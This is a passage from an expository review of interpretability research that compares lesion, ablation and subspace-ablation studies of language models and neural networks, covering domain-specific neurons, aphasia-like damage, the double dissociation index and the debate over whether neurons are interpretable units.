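The researchers then set the neurons on one task's list to their values on the alternative prompt and tested the model on each of the other tasks. They excluded a lesion's effect on the task used to select it, so a deficit had to extend to different questions. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. Every model showed this contrast, with drops ranging from 18.2% to 26.4% within domains and from 2.1% to 3.8% across them.

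The averages conceal large differences between the domains. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons ablated, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons ablated, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
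| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The contrast was statistically significant for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning, but not for social reasoning (p = 0.07 for the effect of its neurons on other domains and 0.15 for the reverse).

### Which domains come apart

Testing for a double dissociation between two domains requires knowing how each lesion affects each domain. Han and colleagues report effects averaged over all the other domains, but these averages are enough to determine whether some pairs doubly dissociate.

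Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. Language lesions lowered scores on the 38 tasks outside language by an average of 0.46 points. If all of that fall came from the 20 formal tasks, their average fall would be 0.46 × 38/20, or about 0.9 points. The same calculation gives at most 0.7 points for the effect of formal lesions on language. Both limits assume that the lesions didn't improve performance in some other domain. By contrast, each domain's own lesions lowered its score by 20 points or more. With zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, the effects are smaller but still crossed.

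The published averages don't show that physical and social reasoning dissociate from each other. Lesions from other domains lowered social accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and 9 of those 37 lesions were for physical tasks. If those nine caused the whole drop, they lowered social accuracy by about 15 points each on average, roughly twice the effect of the social lesions. This is an extreme case, but the averages don't rule it out. The full table of effects for each pair of domains would show whether the two dissociate.

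The sample outputs mentioned at the start, in which one lesion spoiled grammar and another physical reasoning, add little to these figures. They come from a single question about rubber bands, and to make the errors visible the researchers zeroed the top 5% of neurons, 50 times as many as in each lesion of the main experiment.

### Meaning, format and the comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social questions mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these topics could produce the same four groups without doing any reasoning.

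Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They scored each grouping from 0, for a chance match with the four domains, to 1, for a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of the four measures of prompt similarity, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a simple vocabulary comparison scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure. The adjusted effect was much smaller for sentence meaning (0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so similarity of meaning probably explains some but not all of the pattern.

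These controls don't fully account for question format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two worked examples and then a new case to label, for example as "floats" or "sinks". Three social tasks use a similar template. These tasks could therefore share neurons that help a model choose between two labels, whatever the subject. This objection applies less to formal reasoning, because its tasks vary more and include the same arithmetic in symbols and in words.

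The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. They counted a pair of prompts as correct only if the model got both right, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but only 3% on formal, 5% on physical and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores were this low mostly because the model preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair.

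GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't clearly separate those from each other. Its ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models, and it fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that the four groups don't come from the questions alone, because GPT-2 should then have shown them too.

This is useful evidence that the pattern isn't an artefact of the questions, but GPT-2 is an imperfect control. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such short lists are noisy. A model that gives the same answer to both prompts may also process them almost identically, which leaves little for attribution patching to measure. The comparison shows that the pattern requires a model that responds to the relevant detail, but it can't show that the neurons carry out the reasoning.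 They might instead help to turn a conclusion into the right kind of word.

### Separate systems or separate parts

The matched prompts are also likely to exclude many hubs, because attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts. Both versions of the question about Ali require the model to read English, recognise a question and produce an answer, so neurons involved only in these tasks may never be listed.

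Zeroing the selected neurons can't show what the excluded ones do. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, when the model has already processed much of the question, and they didn't ablate attention heads. Their results are therefore consistent with the four domains having separate parts that rely on many shared components.

This would also explain the apparent conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues. Comparing sentences with non-words selects any unit the model uses to read meaningful text. Every verbal task needs these units, so removing them makes a model incoherent. Comparing "the keys" with "the key" excludes most of them and selects neurons that help choose between "are" and "is", so removing those neurons causes grammatical errors. The two studies also differ in the kind and number of units, so the choice of comparison may be only part of the explanation.

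Some neurons were still shared between domains after this selection. An overlap of 3.0% means two lists have about 6% of their neurons in common, or roughly 76 of 1,311 in the smallest model. Chance alone would produce only one or two shared neurons. In a chart of neurons by layer, Han and colleagues label neurons "Shared" if they are on the lists of two or more domains, but they didn't ablate them separately. Comparing the effect of ablating the shared neurons with the effect of ablating an equal number from a single domain would show whether the shared ones act as hubs.

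Longer lists contain more shared neurons. The table shows overlaps averaged over the six models and falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Fall within domains | Fall across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
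| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Random lists of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, so chance explains little of the 10.2% overlap. The most influential neurons are the most specialised, and lower-ranked ones serve more domains. A lesion of the top 5% is still selective, but it lowers accuracy in the other domains slightly more (16.6 points) than the smallest lesion lowers it in the target domain (15.0 points).

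### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Other researchers have asked whether language itself can fail in distinct ways, as it did in Broca's and Wernicke's patients. In Broca's aphasia, people speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out word endings and small words such as "the" and "is", but they understand others relatively well. In Wernicke's aphasia, people speak fluently, but their speech has little content and includes wrong words or sounds, and they understand others poorly.

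If the analogy held, one lesion would damage a model's grammar and largely spare comprehension, while another would leave its sentences fluent but empty and impair comprehension. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such lesions. The researchers first trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it on 259 examples of "model scrambles", such as endless repetition and stray brackets, so that it wouldn't label a collapsed model's output as aphasic. The classifier was right on 83% of new transcripts.

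Their search method, CLAMP, has three steps:

1. Zero each attention head alone, have the model tell the story, and rank the heads by how likely the classifier thinks it is that the answer shows the target type of aphasia.
2. Zero the heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the lesion doesn't need to stay above 50%.

The targets were Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any kind. Combining these three targets with seven models and two stories gave 42 settings, and CLAMP reached its target in 38. Methods that chose the lesion from the transcripts instead of the classifier succeeded in at most 10. With four newer Qwen models included, CLAMP succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. In one case, zeroing 101 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me," though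 its output still included a statement that it knew the story.

### Why the lesions don't separate the two types

For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across all pairs, they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. One would expect this if most heads affect a single quantity, such as general coherence.

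The targeted type also failed to carry over to other prompts. The researchers gave the damaged models the other story and five further prompts, such as "Tell me about your first job". Only 1 of 184 scored answers from models with Broca or Wernicke lesions showed the intended type. But the damage still affected other tasks, as models with any of the 54 successful lesions got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 before the damage.

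The comprehension and repetition scores don't follow the human pattern either. Thirteen combinations of model and story have both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion. The model did worse on the short questions with the Broca lesion in nine of them, and with the Wernicke lesion in only two. Patients would be expected to show the reverse, since comprehension is better preserved in Broca's aphasia. But the Broca lesions were sometimes much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

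A search this flexible can easily fit the peculiarities of one answer. It tries hundreds of heads and many combinations, and stops when a single text crosses the threshold. One answer counted as a success for Broca's aphasia is the grammatical sentence "You have to ask for it!" The lesions are also fragile. The researchers restored the normal output of one ablated head at a time while the model read the prompt. For the typical lesion, this removed the target type for 83% of the heads. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and only 13% as normal speech.

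CLAMP found that damaging attention heads can produce text resembling either type of aphasia, but it didn't find a double dissociation. The lesions that produced such text ranged from one head to 578 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B, which also makes it unlikely that they all correspond to a particular language function.

The same researchers had more success steering intact models. They calculated the average difference in the residual stream between transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, and added it while the model generated text. On prompts that weren't used to choose the settings, 58% of the answers steered towards Broca's aphasia seemed Broca-like to at least one of two experts, compared with 17% of those steered towards Wernicke's. For Wernicke-like speech, the figures were 57% with Wernicke steering and 12% with Broca steering. The effects are crossed, but because steering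 doesn't remove any part of the model, they don't show that it has two parts whose loss would cause the two styles of speech.

### Experts, attention and MLPs

Mixture-of-experts models might be easier to damage selectively, because they divide each MLP layer into separate experts. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared such a model, OLMoE, with OLMo, a similar model with ordinary MLPs. They trained copies of each on speech from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, ranked the experts or MLP neurons by their contribution to that training, and disabled the top-ranked ones in the original models.

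These lesions caused more systematic, aphasia-like decline than random lesions of the same size, and the link between components and types of aphasia was more localised in OLMoE. But an expert contains many neurons, so lesions of experts may look more localised partly because the units are larger. Wang and colleagues also note that apparent locality in mixture-of-experts models may come from how they route tokens.

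The main outcome is the Aphasia Quotient, a clinical score from 0 to 100 that combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. It measures severity, so a fall in the score can't distinguish Broca's aphasia from Wernicke's. The method also selects the components that change most readily when a model learns to imitate patients, and these aren't necessarily the ones whose loss would make the model speak like a patient.

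*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* damaged every part of five models with about a billion parameters each and recorded whatever symptoms appeared, whereas CLAMP searched for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia. The researchers zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix at a time. Another language model then checked more than 112,000 outputs for symptoms of aphasia.

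Damage to MLPs more often led to text that was unclear, relied on stock phrases or wandered off topic, while damage to attention disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. Errors of syntax and meaning were more common after damage to early layers, and problems with fluency and word forms were more common after damage to the later middle layers.

The contrast between attention and MLPs recurred across model families. It also remained when the researchers compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms, which matters because lesioning the same percentage of each matrix removes more weights from larger matrices. In Llama 3.2-1B, for example, each MLP matrix has four times as many weights as the query matrix.

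Even so, this is at most a weak double dissociation. The largest reported difference for a single symptom was 2.2 percentage points, and at least one symptom appeared in 59% of answers after MLP damage and 57% after attention damage. The averages are good evidence that the two mechanisms contribute differently to language, but they don't show that a lesion can impair one function and spare another.

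The researchers also compared the models with 6,000 samples of human speech, scored for the same symptoms. Some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia more than others did, but the mixtures of symptoms were largely unlike those of patients. CLAMP's success is compatible with this result because CLAMP selected lesions that made a single answer resemble a type of aphasia. The researchers conclude that the human syndromes depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and that not every damaged language system would produce them.

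## Dissociations between subspaces rather than units

Removing whole units can't separate two abilities that use the same units in different combinations, even if the abilities are otherwise independent. Researchers can instead remove a direction, which is a fixed combination of units, or a subspace, which is a set of directions.

### Two functions in two units

Suppose a small network has two units and performs two tasks. On each input, the correct answer to task A is *a* and the correct answer to task B is *b*, each of which is either +1 or −1. If unit 1 held *a* and unit 2 held *b*, removing either unit would impair just one task. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that each unit holds a mixture:

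unit 1 = (*a* − *b*) / √2

unit 2 = (*a* + *b*) / √2

The rest of the network can still recover both answers exactly. Adding the units and dividing by √2 gives *a*, and subtracting unit 1 from unit 2 and dividing by √2 gives *b*.

If a researcher zeroes unit 1, both calculations give (*a* + *b*)/2. This is correct for both tasks when *a* and *b* are equal. When they differ, it is 0 and the network has to guess, so accuracy falls to 75% on each task. Removing the direction for task A means subtracting the contribution of *a* from both units, which leaves −*b*/√2 in unit 1 and *b*/√2 in unit 2. The network must then guess on task A but still gets every answer right on task B.

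| Removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Both units | 50% | 50% |
| Direction for A | 50% | 100% |
| Direction for B | 100% | 50% |

Removing units in groups, which can expose a dissociation hidden by redundancy, wouldn't help here because each unit serves both tasks equally.

The two directions in this example are perpendicular. If they met at 60 degrees, no rotation could place each on its own axis, because rotations preserve angles. A map that also stretches or shears the space could align them with the axes.

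### Three kinds of map

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in recurrent networks, image models and language models. They multiply a layer's activity *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

*Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_res]

The first two blocks are the subspaces for functions A and B. The residual subspace, which is unrelated to the residual stream, holds everything else. To ablate a subspace, the researchers apply *Q*, set that subspace's block to zero, and then apply the inverse of *Q*.

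They compare three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of ordinary units.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space but preserves all lengths and angles.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space. The researchers limit its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest.

For the recurrent networks, they trained the map together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the answers to task A from *z*_A alone, and the other had to produce the answers to task B from *z*_B alone. Each block therefore had to contain enough information for its own task, but the objective did not require it to exclude information about the other task.

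Language models have no such pair of task outputs, so Saha and colleagues trained the map on similarity between sentences. For each sentence, they supplied a paraphrase and a second sentence with the same grammatical template but different words. Training pulled the paraphrase closer to the original in the semantic block, and the second sentence closer to it in the syntactic block, relative to other sentences.

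### The double dissociation index

For the recurrent networks, the researchers measured what each ablation did to behaviour and combined the four changes in accuracy into a double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max[min(Δ₁sel, Δ₂sel) − max(Δ₁col, Δ₂col), 0]

Here Δsel is the drop in accuracy on the task an ablation is meant to impair, and Δcol is the drop on the other task. The index is the smaller Δsel minus the larger Δcol, or zero if that difference is negative.

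One set of networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue indicating which to report. The table gives average accuracy in ten of these networks.

| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing would score 50%, so the highest index these networks could normally reach is about 0.37, not 1. Indices from tasks with different chance levels aren't directly comparable.

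A positive index always means a true crossover, but an index of zero doesn't rule one out. Suppose lesion 1 lowers task A by 10 points and task B by 12, while lesion 2 lowers A by 5 and B by 40. This is a crossover, but the index is zero because lesion 1 lowers A less than B.

### Recurrent networks

The main experiment used 256-unit recurrent networks, which an earlier group had studied for signs of specialisation. Each network learned 11 tasks, all with more than 95% accuracy. In the Anti task, the network must point in the opposite direction to a stimulus. In the DM1 task, it must report the stronger of two stimuli.

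Some networks had softplus units, whose output stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises with positive ones. Others had tanh units, whose output varies between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues measured how specialised each unit was by comparing how much its activity varied during the two tasks. By their criterion, 74% of softplus units specialised in either Anti or DM1, compared with 30% of tanh units.

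| Parts removed | DDI with softplus units | DDI with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. Tasks in the tanh networks therefore separate much as they do in the two-unit example, along combinations of units but barely along the units themselves. In the softplus networks, removing ordinary units is nearly as selective as removing subspaces.

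The motion-and-colour networks, which also had tanh units, required an even more flexible method. Neither units nor rotated subspaces gave an index much above zero, whether the subspaces had 2 dimensions or 50. With an invertible map, the index reached 0.277 at 15 dimensions per subspace and then levelled off.

Saha and colleagues also used an older method to find the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion or colour evidence. Each direction explained about 77% of the variance in its variable, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. A direction can carry information that the network doesn't need or can get elsewhere.

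### Whether a flexible map creates the separation

An invertible map can put any set of linearly independent directions on separate axes, so finding such a map is weak evidence of a dissociation. To test for one, researchers need to remove each subspace in turn and check that its own task fails while the other survives. Even if both tasks pass this test, fitting a map with thousands of adjustable numbers might produce a split that depends more on the search than on the network's structure.

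Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion-and-colour networks, random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The random maps are a weak control because they weren't trained to separate anything. The maps trained on shuffled answers are a fairer comparison because the training procedure is the same, but shuffling leaves no real task for them to learn.

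Pairs of real tasks that share a computation make a better control. DM1 was paired with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with another in which the network must also ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most about 0.05 for these pairs, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for Anti and DM1. The method evidently doesn't separate every pair of tasks.

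Swin-Base, an image model, gave similar results when tested with retrieval instead of ablation. An invertible map separated the content of a picture from its artistic style, but not when the labels were shuffled. As expected, it did not separate the exact content of a picture from its broader category, because anything that identifies the content also identifies the category.

These controls make it very unlikely that the map alone produces the separation, but the size of the effect may still be inflated. The values 0.70 and 0.47 are the highest for any invertible-map setting the researchers tried. During training, they kept the version of each map that scored best on an estimate of selective damage, and they started the more flexible maps from the solutions of simpler ones. The procedure itself therefore produces some improvement from units to rotations to invertible maps. Testing on new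 trials guards against overfitting to particular trials but doesn't correct for these choices.

The motion subspace might hold only the evidence about motion, and the colour subspace only the evidence about colour, while a single shared mechanism makes the decision. Removing the motion evidence would then impair motion judgements by depriving that mechanism of its input, much as a blindfold impairs reading. This would still be a double dissociation, but between two kinds of information rather than two decision mechanisms.

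### What the residual subspace holds

If the networks have a shared mechanism, part of it may lie in the residual subspace. Removing that subspace from the motion-and-colour networks lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both tasks, the kind of broad damage expected from removing a hub.

In another respect the residual is unlike a hub, because it is a large part of the network with only moderate importance. Even with the largest subspaces tested, 50 dimensions each, it would contain 156 of the 256 dimensions. Removing it did less than half as much damage to each task as removing that task's own, much smaller subspace. A few of the residual's dimensions could still be hubs, but removing them all at once can't show whether they are. The experiment also lacks a matched control, such as a random subspace of the same size.

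Saha and colleagues suggest that the residual may contain computations that both tasks use, extra copies of information about either task, or information relevant to neither. They found information relevant to neither task in Swin-Base when they trained a map to separate content from category and ignored style. Of the three blocks, the residual was the best at finding pictures in the same style. In a language model, the residual left after separating syntax and meaning could contain arithmetic, factual knowledge and almost everything else the model can do.

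### Syntax and meaning in language models

The paper's language-model experiments tested whether each subspace could be used to find the right kind of similar sentence. They didn't measure behaviour after an ablation, although the abstract describes syntax and semantics as dissociating under subspace ablation.

The researchers trained their maps on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to supply the sentences that shared a template. They tested the maps on 627 other sentences. For each one, the target in the syntactic test was one sentence with the same template among 70 paraphrases, and the target in the semantic test was one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same template. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same template as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting".

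The syntax score is the syntactic subspace's advantage on the syntactic test:

syntax score = (accuracy of syntactic subspace − accuracy of semantic subspace) / accuracy of syntactic subspace

A syntax score of 0 means the two subspaces do equally well, and a score of 1 means only the syntactic subspace ever succeeds. The semantic score reverses the roles. Each cell gives the syntax score, then the semantic score, counting only the nearest sentence.

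| Model | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The first column differs greatly from the other two in every model. Groups of units separate the two kinds of similarity poorly or not at all, while rotated subspaces separate them well. The result for rotations is more convincing because retrieval depends on distances, which a rotation of the whole space preserves. An invertible map can change distances by magnifying minor differences.

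The scores are also ratios, so they don't show how often either subspace finds the right sentence. If the syntactic subspace succeeded 16% of the time and the semantic one 1%, the score would still be 0.94.

It is less certain that the subspaces represent syntax and meaning. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words, so the semantic subspace may partly detect vocabulary. The sentences about whales and dolphins share "through", "their" and "when", so the syntactic subspace may partly detect small grammatical words. The researchers report that sentences with the same template rarely have identical tokens in the same positions, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They ran the controls with shuffled labels and overlapping functions on the recurrent networks and image models, but not on language models.

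Even a perfect retrieval score would show only that a layer contains separable information about syntax and meaning. The direction that predicted the motion evidence also contained information, yet removing it had almost no effect. To show a dissociation, researchers would need to remove each subspace at every token while the model runs, then test both grammar and comprehension. Saha and colleagues call such behavioural tests a natural next step for their image and language experiments.

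### The case for neurons

Doubts about neurons strengthened the case for studying directions. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are "polysemantic": they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

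Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes furthest, and argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending a single concept to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself".

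Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

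The audits classify what neurons do, but they don't measure how removing those neurons affects the model. Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire did use ablation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The strongest neurons change from token to token, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

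The experiment by Tigges and colleagues also left one potential hub intact, the shared expert, which is active on every token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). In separate tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

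Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact.

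### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use "unit" to mean different things. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all studied MLP neurons. For language models, Saha and colleagues used the output of the second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens of a sentence, so their units are in effect dimensions of the residual stream.

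An MLP neuron is linked to a direction in that stream because it adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Suppose the two units in the rotation example are residual dimensions. One MLP neuron could write *a* by adding the same amount to both dimensions, and another could write *b* by subtracting from the first and adding to the second. Each neuron would then serve only one task, even though each dimension would serve both.

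GPT-2 XL may be a real example of this. Saha and colleagues' test found no separation between syntax and meaning in its residual dimensions. That result is compatible with Cammarata's judgment, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the model have one main meaning.

The recurrent networks are harder to reconcile with the view that neurons are always the right units. Their tanh units are neurons, since each applies a nonlinear function, yet they mixed the two tasks. The MLP neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied use the SiLU function, which, like softplus, stays near zero for strongly negative inputs. They may therefore be more like the softplus units, which did specialise, but no experiment has tested this. Han and colleagues found a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning by ablating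 MLP neurons, which is consistent with this idea.

The two sides also mean different things by specialisation. A neuron can have a single meaning and still be a hub. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is easy to understand, but it helps with questions about both computer security and the Bible. A neuron that detected question marks would be simpler still, and every task posed as a question might use it. So evidence that most neurons have a single meaning doesn't show that most of them serve only one ability.

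Researchers could compare the two kinds of unit by applying all three maps to the MLP neurons and the residual dimensions of one language model, then ablating the resulting groups. If neurons are the right units for separating syntax from meaning, a permutation of the neurons should work almost as well as an invertible map, as it did in the softplus networks. If a rotation worked much better than a permutation, separating the two abilities would require combinations of neurons, even if every neuron were individually interpretable.
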